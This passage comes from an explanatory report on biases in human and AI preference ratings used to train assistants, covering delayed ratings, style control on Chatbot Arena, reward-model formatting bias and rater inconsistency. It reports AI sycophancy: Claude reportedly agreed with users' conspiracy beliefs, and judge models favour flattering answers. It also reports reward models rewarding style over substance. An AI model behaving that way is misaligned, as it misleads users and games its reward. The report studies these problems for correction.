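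Simulating too short a period causes a similar problem. Liang and colleagues prove that the consequences left out matter less as the simulation gets longer, at a rate that depends on how much the person cares about the future. If each month counts 90% as much as the one before, a ten-month simulation could still miss up to 31% of everything that matters, and a thirty-month simulation could miss 4%. Ten months is enough to judge a dishwasher, but a decision to leave a marriage may need longer.

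The simulation is also much harder to get right for personal advice. An assistant trained with hindsight has no incentive to mislead the user about the outcome, but it still learns to recommend whatever the world model overrates. If the world model underestimates how often blunt messages end friendships, training will reward recommending blunt messages, however honestly the assistant presents them. The world model cannot easily ignore the conversation either. It can check a television's resolution against a list, but its information about a user's sister probably comes from the user's own account, which the assistant may already have influenced.

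### Waiting for real consequences

Real outcomes avoid the errors of a simulation, but they are difficult to collect. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation straight after it and again later. The extension monitors the user's Gmail for a message on the same subject, such as a hotel booking after a conversation about a trip. When it finds one, it shows the user the original conversation and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

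Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. They changed their rating of trust 40 times, 32 of them downwards. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another raised a rating after reading several papers on the topic.

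The fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but the researchers tested five qualities, and chance alone would produce at least one result below 0.05 in about 23% of such studies. Gebreegziabher and colleagues present the findings as exploratory. They also can't tell whether participants had become better judges or were showing hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was obvious once it is known.

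Their matching method shows how hard it is to connect an outcome with the conversation that led to it. To match an email to a conversation, the extension divides the number of different words that appear in both by the number that appear in either, and requires a result above 0.5. If a conversation contains 400 different words and an email 150, the result can't exceed 0.375 even if every word in the email also appears in the conversation, so a brief confirmation can't match a long discussion. The method also misses anything that happens in person, which includes most of what follows from advice about a relationship.

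People who respond later may be unrepresentative. Suppose 1,000 people send a message that an assistant drafted, and 300 of them regret it. If 10% of those with regrets come back to complain and 2% of the others come back to say thank you, the developer hears from 30 unhappy users and 14 happy ones. Regret then appears to affect 68% of users instead of 30%. Following up only on thumbs-ups would also distort the results, because those ratings can only stay the same or fall, and some would fall through random error alone.

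A changed rating also doesn't show why the user changed it. Someone who withdraws a thumbs-up may have discovered an error in the answer, or may just be in a worse mood. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found the same problem in hypothetical decisions about allocating kidneys. Participants' choices shifted over several days, but the choices alone couldn't show why, and the researchers recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

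A developer could ask only a random sample of users to rate their conversations again later, then use the results to decide how much to discount immediate ratings of the same kind. If approval of relationship advice fell from 84% to 70% after a month, each thumbs-up for such advice should count for less. With a thousand replies, the developer could estimate the later rate to within about three percentage points, as long as the people who replied were typical. The developer would have to be able to contact users again, but Claude's thumbs ratings are anonymous.

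### Liking less and wanting more

A month of use can change how people feel about an assistant even if nothing goes wrong. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the chatbot's internal activations to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have lived experiences. Each participant used one randomly assigned version and rated it after every conversation.

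In the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to four points because participants had gradually tired of the warm chatbots and grown to like the cold ones. A developer who trained on first-day ratings would overestimate how much people value warmth, although participants still rated the warm chatbots higher on the last day.

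Signs of attachment, by contrast, increased. Participants reported more sadness at the end of conversations as the weeks went by, and their sadness rose slightly faster with the warm chatbots. Most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access, so part of it may be an ordinary reaction to an ending. People who had used a warm chatbot were also about six points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Warmth had no measurable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

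Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. The rates would be roughly 25% with a warm chatbot and 21% with a cold one, so most people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one too.

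Given these results, the choice of what to ask later matters. Asking how engaging the chatbot was would reduce the warm versions' advantage by more than half. Asking whether people wanted to continue, or counting how many came back, could increase it. In this experiment, helpfulness ratings could also have been useful to the developer from the start, because participants rated the warm chatbots no more helpful than the cold ones, on average, and the comparison didn't change significantly over the month.

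The product may also influence the preferences by which people later judge it. In experiments described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. If those people later approve of having confided in a chatbot, their approval may partly result from using it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines "reflective endorsement" as whether a person still supports what happened, judging by the preferences they hold at the end of a chosen period. By that definition, the answer can depend on when the period ends, and an assistant could do well by changing what its users want. More data can't settle whether a later preference should count more than an earlier one.

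### Beliefs that survive the consequences

Delaying the rating helps least with the false beliefs in the Claude study. Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies after Claude agreed with them, then ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Sharma and colleagues report that most of these users kept believing and did not express regret, even though some had lost money or damaged their relationships. A thumbs-up a month later from a user who still believed would be no more reliable than the first one.

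Simulated consequences could fail in the same way. Suppose a user believes that a neighbour is spying on them, and the simulation shows the neighbour refusing to speak to them after being accused. The user may take the silence as proof of the spying. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study accepted what they learned about the product, but someone who believes in a conspiracy may reject any source that contradicts it.

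The developer then has to rely on someone other than the user to identify the belief as false. A judge model can't determine whether a particular neighbour is spying, but it can detect that Claude claimed certainty without evidence, and penalise that whether or not the claim is true. To do so reliably, it would have to process whole conversations, because most of these cases escalated over many exchanges. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time.

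## Length, formatting and jargon: subtracting the effect of style

Style is the easiest bias to measure, and researchers have several ways to estimate its effect and subtract it. But people sometimes prefer a long or neatly arranged answer because it is better, and subtracting the effect of style then removes a quality they wanted.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, renamed Arena in January 2026, hides the models' names from voters and scores each model by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes. In 2024, the small GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high, and Claude ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, responded in August with a correction called style control.

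Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B + c × d)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, d is the difference in style between their answers, and c is how much that difference sways the vote. For length, the difference is:

d = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

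Dividing by the total makes 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) count for more when the answers are short. The resulting value is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. Li and colleagues included similar terms for headers, bold text and lists, and estimated all the strengths and style effects together.

Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, which is 0.41 in log odds. Its answers are twice as long as the rival's, so d is 1/3, and the estimate of c for length is 0.90. Length then accounts for 0.30 of the 0.41. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

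A correction of that size matters in a close ranking. On the usual Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, 0.30 corresponds to 52 points. Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard on 22 November, and only 34 points separated the first from the fifteenth.

The regression can separate a model's strength from its style because the same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others. If a model wins 65% of votes when its answer is longer than its rival's and 55% when the lengths match, its strength can't explain the gap, so the regression attributes the gap to length.

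Length had much more influence than formatting. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

Arena still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*, and has applied the same technique to other biases, developing terms for emoji and for how positive an answer sounds. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that votes in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had been answering, so Arena added a term for each bias. But in August 2025 it made the formula without style control the default for its search leaderboard, because style seemed to affect votes differently there.

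Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. This seems sensible because Chai's users sent fewer messages when replies took a second longer.

These corrections change a ranking without changing the models in it. But votes like these are also used to train reward models, and a reward model trained on uncorrected votes can learn to score style as if it were quality. Since July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the site has offered rankings by reward models built on millions of its visitors' preferences.

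### Isolating one feature at a time

In real votes, style varies along with everything else about an answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to change one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

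For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. A language model then rewrote each answer to add the feature. In one example, a plain sentence about blood pressure became "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". The model then rewrote the new version to remove the feature. Rewriting can change an answer in other ways, such as making it smoother, so the researchers ignored the original and compared the two rewritten versions, which should both show those side effects.

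Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Overall, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, a figure the paper calls miscalibration. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Judge models chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

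The reward models tended to choose responses that had these features, with an average correlation of +0.36 across the five, while people were slightly more likely to choose responses without them (an average of −0.12).

The 89.5% figure is less worrying than it looks, because people chose the structured answers about as often as the reward models did. The figure also measures only how often a model scored the structured answer higher, not by how much. If two answers are otherwise equal, a bonus of 0.05 for lists makes a reward model choose the list every time, even though that gap predicts that only 51% of human votes would go to the list. A bonus that small would seldom outweigh a real difference in quality.

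Some of the models' bias probably came from their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the collection used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%.

People in the experiment liked jargon less than one would expect from those training labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues think that isolating a feature may have made it more noticeable. The instructions may also have contributed, since participants had to justify their choices in detail. Someone who has to explain a preference for "hemodynamic homeostasis" may reconsider it, in which case these judgements would be closer to reflective preferences than quick votes on a website are.

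### How little biased data is enough

A reward model can acquire a strong formatting bias from very few examples. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with a public dataset and removed every example that contained the format they were testing. They then added pairs in which the same answer appeared with and without that format, always labelling the formatted version as better. This table shows how often the resulting reward models chose the formatted version of an answer:

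| Biased pairs added, relative to the original data | Chose bold text | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 100 biased pairs, in a dataset of at most 71,600, were enough to raise the preference for lists by 20 percentage points. But these pairs were unusually effective because the two answers in each differed only in format. The reward model could predict the label only by learning to reward format, and nothing in the rest of the data contradicted that preference. In ordinary preference data, answers with lists sometimes win and sometimes lose, so 100 careless votes would probably have much less effect.

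The bias grew when Zhang and colleagues used the reward models to train a policy. A version of Llama 3 that already used plenty of bold text and lists used more of both after DPO, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither. Methods that repeatedly generate and score new answers increased the bias more than training once on a fixed set. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can add bold text more easily than it can improve its content.

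Replacing human raters with a judge model may make style bias worse. In votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones contained bold text. In a set of comparisons that GPT-4 judged, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. GPT-4 also favoured emoji and links, while people did not.

### Correcting the training data

To remove the bias toward formatting, Zhang and colleagues deleted the formatted answers from the training data. The resulting reward model chose bold text and lists only about half the time, as an unbiased one should. But they had to delete 57% of the data, and the model's average accuracy fell from about 84% to 78% across the four categories of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers.

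They got better results by giving the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for format. During training, a penalty discouraged the quality score from rising or falling with the amount of bold text or the number of lists. The format score could account for any influence formatting had on the labels. This removed the bias about as well as deletion did, and accuracy on RewardBench was about 86%.

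Bharadwaj and colleagues added data instead, a method known as counterfactual data augmentation. For jargon, it works like this:

1. Take existing preference pairs and label each answer according to whether it contains jargon.
2. Select the pairs in which neither answer does.
3. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer in jargon.
4. Add the new pair to the data, with the original preferred answer still marked as the winner.
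5. Mix in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, so that the data don't become too artificial.
6. Fine-tune the reward model on the result.

After this training, reward models disagreed with people on 32.5% of pairs, down 6.9 percentage points. The average difference between how often models and people chose the altered answer fell by 10.6 points, to 10.0. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed.

The averages cover features that changed in opposite directions. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had originally chosen structured answers as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often, so there was no excess to remove. With only 100 pairs for each feature, some of the increase may be due to chance, but Bharadwaj and colleagues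 attribute it to overcorrection.

The fourth step makes overcorrection likely, because the altered answer always loses. If the structured answer wins 655 of 1,000 pairs in which only one answer is structured, as in the training data, adding 310 pairs in which it loses would make its wins and losses equal. Adding 1,000 would cut its win rate to 33% (655 of 2,000), and the reward model would learn to penalise lists. The developer therefore has to measure what people want before deciding how many pairs to add. If people actually prefer lists 65.5% of the time, it may be best to add none.

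### Correcting the scores afterwards

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, left both the data and the reward model alone and corrected the scores. They take a large set of answers that the reward model has already scored and estimate the average score at each length. The corrected gap between two answers is:

corrected gap = (r_A − r_B) − (m_A − m_B)

Here r is an answer's score and m is the average score of answers of about the same length. Suppose answer A has 2,000 characters and scores 3.0, while B has 800 characters and scores 2.5. If the averages at those lengths are 2.8 and 2.0, the corrected gap is the score gap minus the gap between the averages, 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. B now wins because it is further above the average for its length.

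Few answers have exactly the same length, so Huang and colleagues estimate the averages by fitting a smooth curve in which answers of similar length carry the most weight. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on a single processor. Across 33 reward models, the correction raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.02 to a gain of 9.22. Models with a stronger length bias generally gained more. The usual length penalty, which here subtracted 0.001 from the score for every character, raised accuracy by an average of 2.18 points.

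Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to label data for DPO, in four combinations of policy and reward model. All four improved on the length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers. That adjustment, however, already favours methods that discourage long answers.

The method assumes that, on average, true quality doesn't depend on length, but this can be false for maths problems. For example, a reward model with no length bias might score correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. If answers that show their working are right 80% of the time and answers without it 60% of the time, their average scores are 0.8 and 0.6. Subtracting these averages leaves a correct answer with working at 0.2 and a correct answer without it at 0.4.

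The correction has created a bias towards short answers. Short answers and answers with working now both score zero on average, so training no longer rewards the policy for showing its working, even though this would solve 20 more problems in every 100.

### When style is part of the answer

Style control has the same weakness, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is an answer that reasons step by step, which may be both longer and better. The regression shows only that longer answers win more votes, which could be because voters favor length or because the longer answers are better.

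Length may be correlated with quality without causing it. An experienced gardener might write longer advice about roses than a beginner because the gardener knows more, and padding the beginner's advice wouldn't improve it. A regression that includes length but not knowledge will attribute to length votes that the gardener won by knowing more, so subtracting the effect of length penalises the gardener.

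In the maths problems, the extra text improves the answers, because a model that writes out the steps is more likely to reach the right one. Removing the steps would make the model worse. Formatting can also be useful, since someone assembling a bookcase can find their place more easily in a numbered list than in a paragraph.

Or length may do nothing except impress the rater. This is the only one of these cases in which it is right to subtract the whole effect of length.

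To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the feature at random and measure something besides approval. For the maths problems, the researcher could randomly instruct the model to show its working or give only the answer, then compare the results with the known solutions. For the bookcase, some people could get the instructions as a list and others could get the same instructions as a paragraph, and the researcher could count their mistakes. If the list led to fewer mistakes, at least some of its extra votes would be justified. Li and colleagues say they want to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

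A simpler way to test whether length alone impresses raters is to pad an answer with sentences that repeat what it already says, then show some raters the padded version and others the original. The padding adds no information, so any extra votes for the padded version are a direct measure of the bias. In the earlier example, length accounted for 0.30 of a model's 0.41 advantage. If padding to the same length added only 0.10, a developer could subtract 0.10 instead of 0.30. The remaining advantage of 0.31 corresponds to a win rate of about 58%, compared with 53% after subtracting the whole effect of length.

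Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs come close to this test, but rewriting an answer sometimes changes its content. Their sample of a lengthened answer about exercise adds two details missing from the original, jogging for at least 30 minutes a day and lower cortisol levels. A rater who chose the longer answer may have wanted that detail. The experiment also measured only which answer people preferred, so it can't show whether the structured answers helped them.

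Arena now also tries to measure factuality directly. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that style control and the new factuality ranking both address the worry that good presentation will lead people to choose an answer full of errors. When Arena announced the ranking in July 2026, it wrote that rewarding style "is not an incorrect thing to do", since communicating well is part of a chatbot's job.

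For the new ranking, a program extracts from each answer the claims that a web search could check, and search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins on factuality, and the margin determines how much the win counts. Arena combines these results with people's votes, giving factuality a weight of 25%. Visitors have to switch this ranking on.

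Arena has checked more than two million claims. About 87% of those from ordinary text conversations were true. Models that did well in the votes tended to be only slightly more accurate, and most of the top models lost points as the weight on factuality increased. This suggests that voters miss many errors, although it doesn't show that style is the reason.

Factuality is also a poor guide by itself. On factuality, an answer with one true claim beats an answer with nine true claims and one false one, even though the second may be far more useful, and an answer that makes no claims can't lose. Arena gives this as a reason to give votes most of the weight.

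For training, a developer could reward accuracy in a similar way and let the policy vary length and format to suit the question. In the maths example, this would preserve the incentive to show working. But about a quarter of Arena's text comparisons contain no claim that a search could check, and padding an answer with true statements would not lower its reward. The developer would still need a separate measure of whether the extra words helped the reader.

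## Raters who contradict themselves: dropping or discounting people

Corrections for style apply to every rater's votes, while filtering or discounting can target people whose ratings seem unreliable. One way to find these people is to ask them the same question twice and see whether their answers match. Another is to compare each person's answers with everyone else's. Ghafouri and colleagues found a lot of self-contradiction in two public datasets. They also found that the more consistent raters held different opinions from the less consistent ones.

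### Four kinds of rating

The idea comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people, when asked the same political question months apart, gave what looked like random answers. Later researchers concluded that people often answer without having an opinion, because they want to cooperate or don't want to seem ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues think that raters do this too, and they divide ratings into four types:

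| Type | What happens | How to test for it | What to do with the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | The rater has no view but has to enter a score | Show the same item again later | Drop or discount it |
| Opinion built on the spot | The rater judges by whatever stands out at that moment | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and treat the rating with caution |
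| Measurement fault | The rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer | Change the order of the answers, and look for high scores given to obvious failures | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may still be unsettled | Check that the rating survives the other tests and fits the rater's views on related items | Train on it |

The same person can produce all four. For example, a rater may have firm views on how a chatbot should discuss politics but no opinion on how it should greet users.

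An opinion formed on the spot can still be informative. A rater who prefers answer A to answer B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible. But when the wording of the question determines the rating, the reward model may learn to respond to the wording.

### How often raters contradicted themselves

One of the datasets, PRISM, contains ratings of chatbot conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries. For the other, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). In each dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms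 were inconsistent.

Both figures are uncertain. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are included, and it was 54.9% in a robustness check on 43,933 pairs. In PluriHarms nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar prompts. In four of those pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. A rater who scored the more harmful prompt 20 points higher was rating correctly but still counted as inconsistent. Based on the breakdown in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies were of this kind. Counting them as consistent would lower the rate to about 20%.

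The three remaining PluriHarms pairs are a better test because the two prompts in each pair ask for the same thing in different words. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

PRISM also has exact repeats. In 44 cases, the same person rated the same reply to the same message from the same model and gave scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers sorted these by hand:

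- They classified 25 as no real opinion, including the greeting that one rater scored 10, 50 and 100.
- They classified 14 as opinions built on the spot. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive.
- They put four down to measurement faults. In one, the chatbot had simply repeated the user's message, and the rater gave it 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.
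- They considered one a genuine but unsettled preference. The rater gave 63 and 85 to a reply that agreed with a political statement.

These proportions describe contradictions and don't show how many ordinary ratings lack an opinion behind them. The researchers also sorted the contradictions using their own sense of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so the results can't independently show that people have none about greetings. Some contradictions may not be real, because the matching steps that the researchers list don't include the earlier conversation. A rater might reasonably give "You're welcome!" 100 after good advice and 50 after poor advice.

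### Dropping the less consistent half

To see how inconsistency affects judgements of harm, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a score for every rater in PluriHarms, where exact repeats don't exist. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated:

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected if the same number of that rater's scores were picked at random

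A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all prompts, while a ratio near 0 means the rater scores everything in the theme alike. On average, the more consistent half of the raters scored content 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half did.

The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it scored above 50 for harm. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. According to its appendix, however, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% figure seems to add the two together. The abstract also presents the 13-point difference between the two halves as the effect of filtering, but dropping one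 half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

That is still a substantial change, and it makes the training data stricter. Whether it improves the data depends on what the ratio measures. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from benign to harmful, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. Suppose one rater scores a theme's five prompts, in order of increasing harm, at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, a variance of 800, and another scores them at 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, a variance of 50. If the variance expected at random is 1,000 for both, their ratios are 0.80 and 0.05. The first rater looks almost random despite distinguishing the prompts clearly, while the second looks very consistent because they called everything harmful. This could account for some of the 13-point gap, although nobody has tested it.

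Age, gender, income, education, politics and psychological measures explained almost none of the raters' inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent raters when recruiting. This also gives some reassurance that the filter wouldn't exclude one demographic group. However, Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores, and that people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ones.

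Nobody has shown that this filter produces better reward models, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave the question open. Some related evidence favours improving the task over removing people. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had people check the labels in preference data before training a reward model on them. The model's average benchmark score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when the checkers saw only the conversation and the two answers, and to 74.2 when they also had guidance written for each item and tools such as a search engine.

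Testing raters for consistency is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but even 20 give only a rough estimate. A rater who is consistent 80% of the time has about a 9% chance of scoring below 70% on 20 repeats, so a 70% cutoff would remove some acceptable raters by chance.

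The test also misses people who always click the same button without reading the answers. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) examined filters for careless annotators on subjective tasks and found that these annotators often answered less randomly than everyone else.

### Weighting raters by reliability

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that needs no repeated questions. It estimates each rater's reliability from how they vote alongside others:

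1. Take the majority vote on each comparison as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives the right answer.
3. Work out the probable right answers again, giving more weight to the raters who did well.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose three raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and they vote A, B and B. If A is really better, the probability of those votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Assuming A and B were equally likely to be better before the vote and the raters err independently, the odds favour A by 4 to 1, even though B won the vote. It would take six 60% raters voting B to outweigh the 90% rater's vote for A.

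Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to preference data in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They allowed for ties and estimated separately how each rater votes when response A is better, when response B is better and when neither is. They dropped the comparisons that the method classified as ties and, in training, gave less weight to the ones on which reliable raters disagreed.

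They tested the method on two small models and two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. The table shows how often a judge model chose the trained model's answers over those of an older GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test. The first figure in each cell is for training on simple votes and the second is for the reliability method. Before this training, Llama 3 scored 36.9% and Qwen2.5 scored 74.4%.

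| Data and training method | Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 43.7% → 46.6% | 78.2% → 77.1% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 36.1% → 37.6% | 82.8% → 85.2% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 51.9% → 53.1% | 81.3% → 80.9% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 35.0% → 36.7% | 74.8% → 76.9% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 6.1% → 26.1% | 56.7% → 64.9% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 40.0% → 41.8% | 76.4% → 78.5% |

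Across Arena-Hard and a second test, AlpacaEval 2, the method improved 32 of 36 scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin. Most of the gains were small. The largest gain on Arena-Hard came where training on simple votes had made the model much worse, and the model trained with the method still did worse than the untrained one.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from knowing which raters were reliable. When Llama 3 was trained on MultiPref with DPO, using the reliability estimates without the extra weighting of comparisons scored 45.4%. Removing the comparisons on which raters had said they were unsure scored 45.2%, though the reliability estimates led by more on AlpacaEval 2. The method also classed 29% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties, up from 12% by simple vote, so some of its benefit may come from discarding close calls.

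A low reliability score doesn't always indicate a poor rater. In MultiPref, which had 227 raters, Huang and colleagues found that the lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had rated very few items. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in for a person. The reliability estimates varied between positions, but the improvement on that dataset is weak evidence that the method can distinguish reliable people.

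### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose ten raters compare flattering drafts with plain ones, and the plain drafts are better. Eight raters always choose the flattering draft and two always choose the plain one. All ten will pass a consistency test. Dawid and Skene's method will label the flattering drafts as better and estimate that the eight raters are excellent and the other two are nearly always wrong.

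The method can then count the two raters' votes in reverse, which is worse than ignoring them. If it estimates that a rater is right only 10% of the time, it treats that rater's vote for the plain draft as evidence, at odds of 9 to 1, that the flattering draft is better. As an error becomes more common among raters, the method penalises those who avoid it more heavily.

Checks for agreement miss errors like this one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that testing the reward model on ratings held back from training will miss them too, because the same workforce produced those ratings. The reward model will seem accurate because it has learned the same error that the held-back ratings contain.

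One proposed audit looks for signs that stressful work is pushing raters towards comforting answers. A developer with access to rater records could check whether people choose comforting answers more often as a shift wears on or after a run of distressing prompts, and whether many raters' choices change at once when their workload or instructions change. Outsiders would have to test the finished model instead. The proposed test for them uses 200 prompts, some about trauma or loneliness and others neutral, and measures features such as how soon the model offers validation and how much validation comes before any practical advice.

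Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot that would only compare three training stages of one open model, to test whether the measurements work. Even a clear difference between the stages wouldn't show that raters' stress had caused it. Showing this would take records of individual raters or a controlled experiment on working conditions.

### When the dissenters are right about themselves

Now suppose the ten raters are comparing formal drafts with informal ones, and eight prefer the informal drafts while two prefer the formal ones. The votes are split as before, but this time nobody has made a mistake. A reliability model will still treat the two as bad raters, because it counts disagreement with the consensus as error.

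This is the most serious objection to weighting people by agreement. Huang and colleagues assume that every comparison has one true preference, which they describe as a statistical summary of differing opinions rather than a single correct answer. But a model trained on that summary will still write informally for everyone.

Consistency tests are fairer to dissenters because they compare each person only with themselves. Both people who like formal drafts would pass, but a rater who is torn, like the one who gave the political reply both 63 and 85, might fail.

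*Balancing Quality and Variation* tested three common ways of finding bad annotators, including measures of agreement, and found that these methods can remove people who hold minority opinions but are not careless. A developer who recruits raters from many backgrounds and then filters out those who disagree gains little from the recruiting. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, lists "post-hoc filtering as diversity-washing" among its themes.

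When each person labels an item only once, it can be impossible to tell dissent from error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined social media posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. Training on majority labels seemed to make models overconfident about the posts that divided annotators. But the paper acknowledges that a 2–1 split may just mean that one person misread the post. Asking that person again would often settle it, so there is reason to repeat questions even in a project that never drops anyone.

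PluriHarms offers some evidence that much disagreement between raters is real. Li and colleagues found that AI models predicted harm scores better when adapted to individual raters, which wouldn't help if raters differed only through random error. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in the same 100 people, so raters can contradict themselves and still differ from one another in lasting ways. But demographic and psychological traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, so they are a poor substitute for asking individuals.

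### Modelling the spread

A developer can train a reward model that records how much people differ, instead of choosing between the majority and the dissenters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains why an ordinary reward model loses this information. It uses the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and could mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most of the chatbot's users come from richer families and would rather read about something else, so training on their preferences teaches it to leave the grant out.

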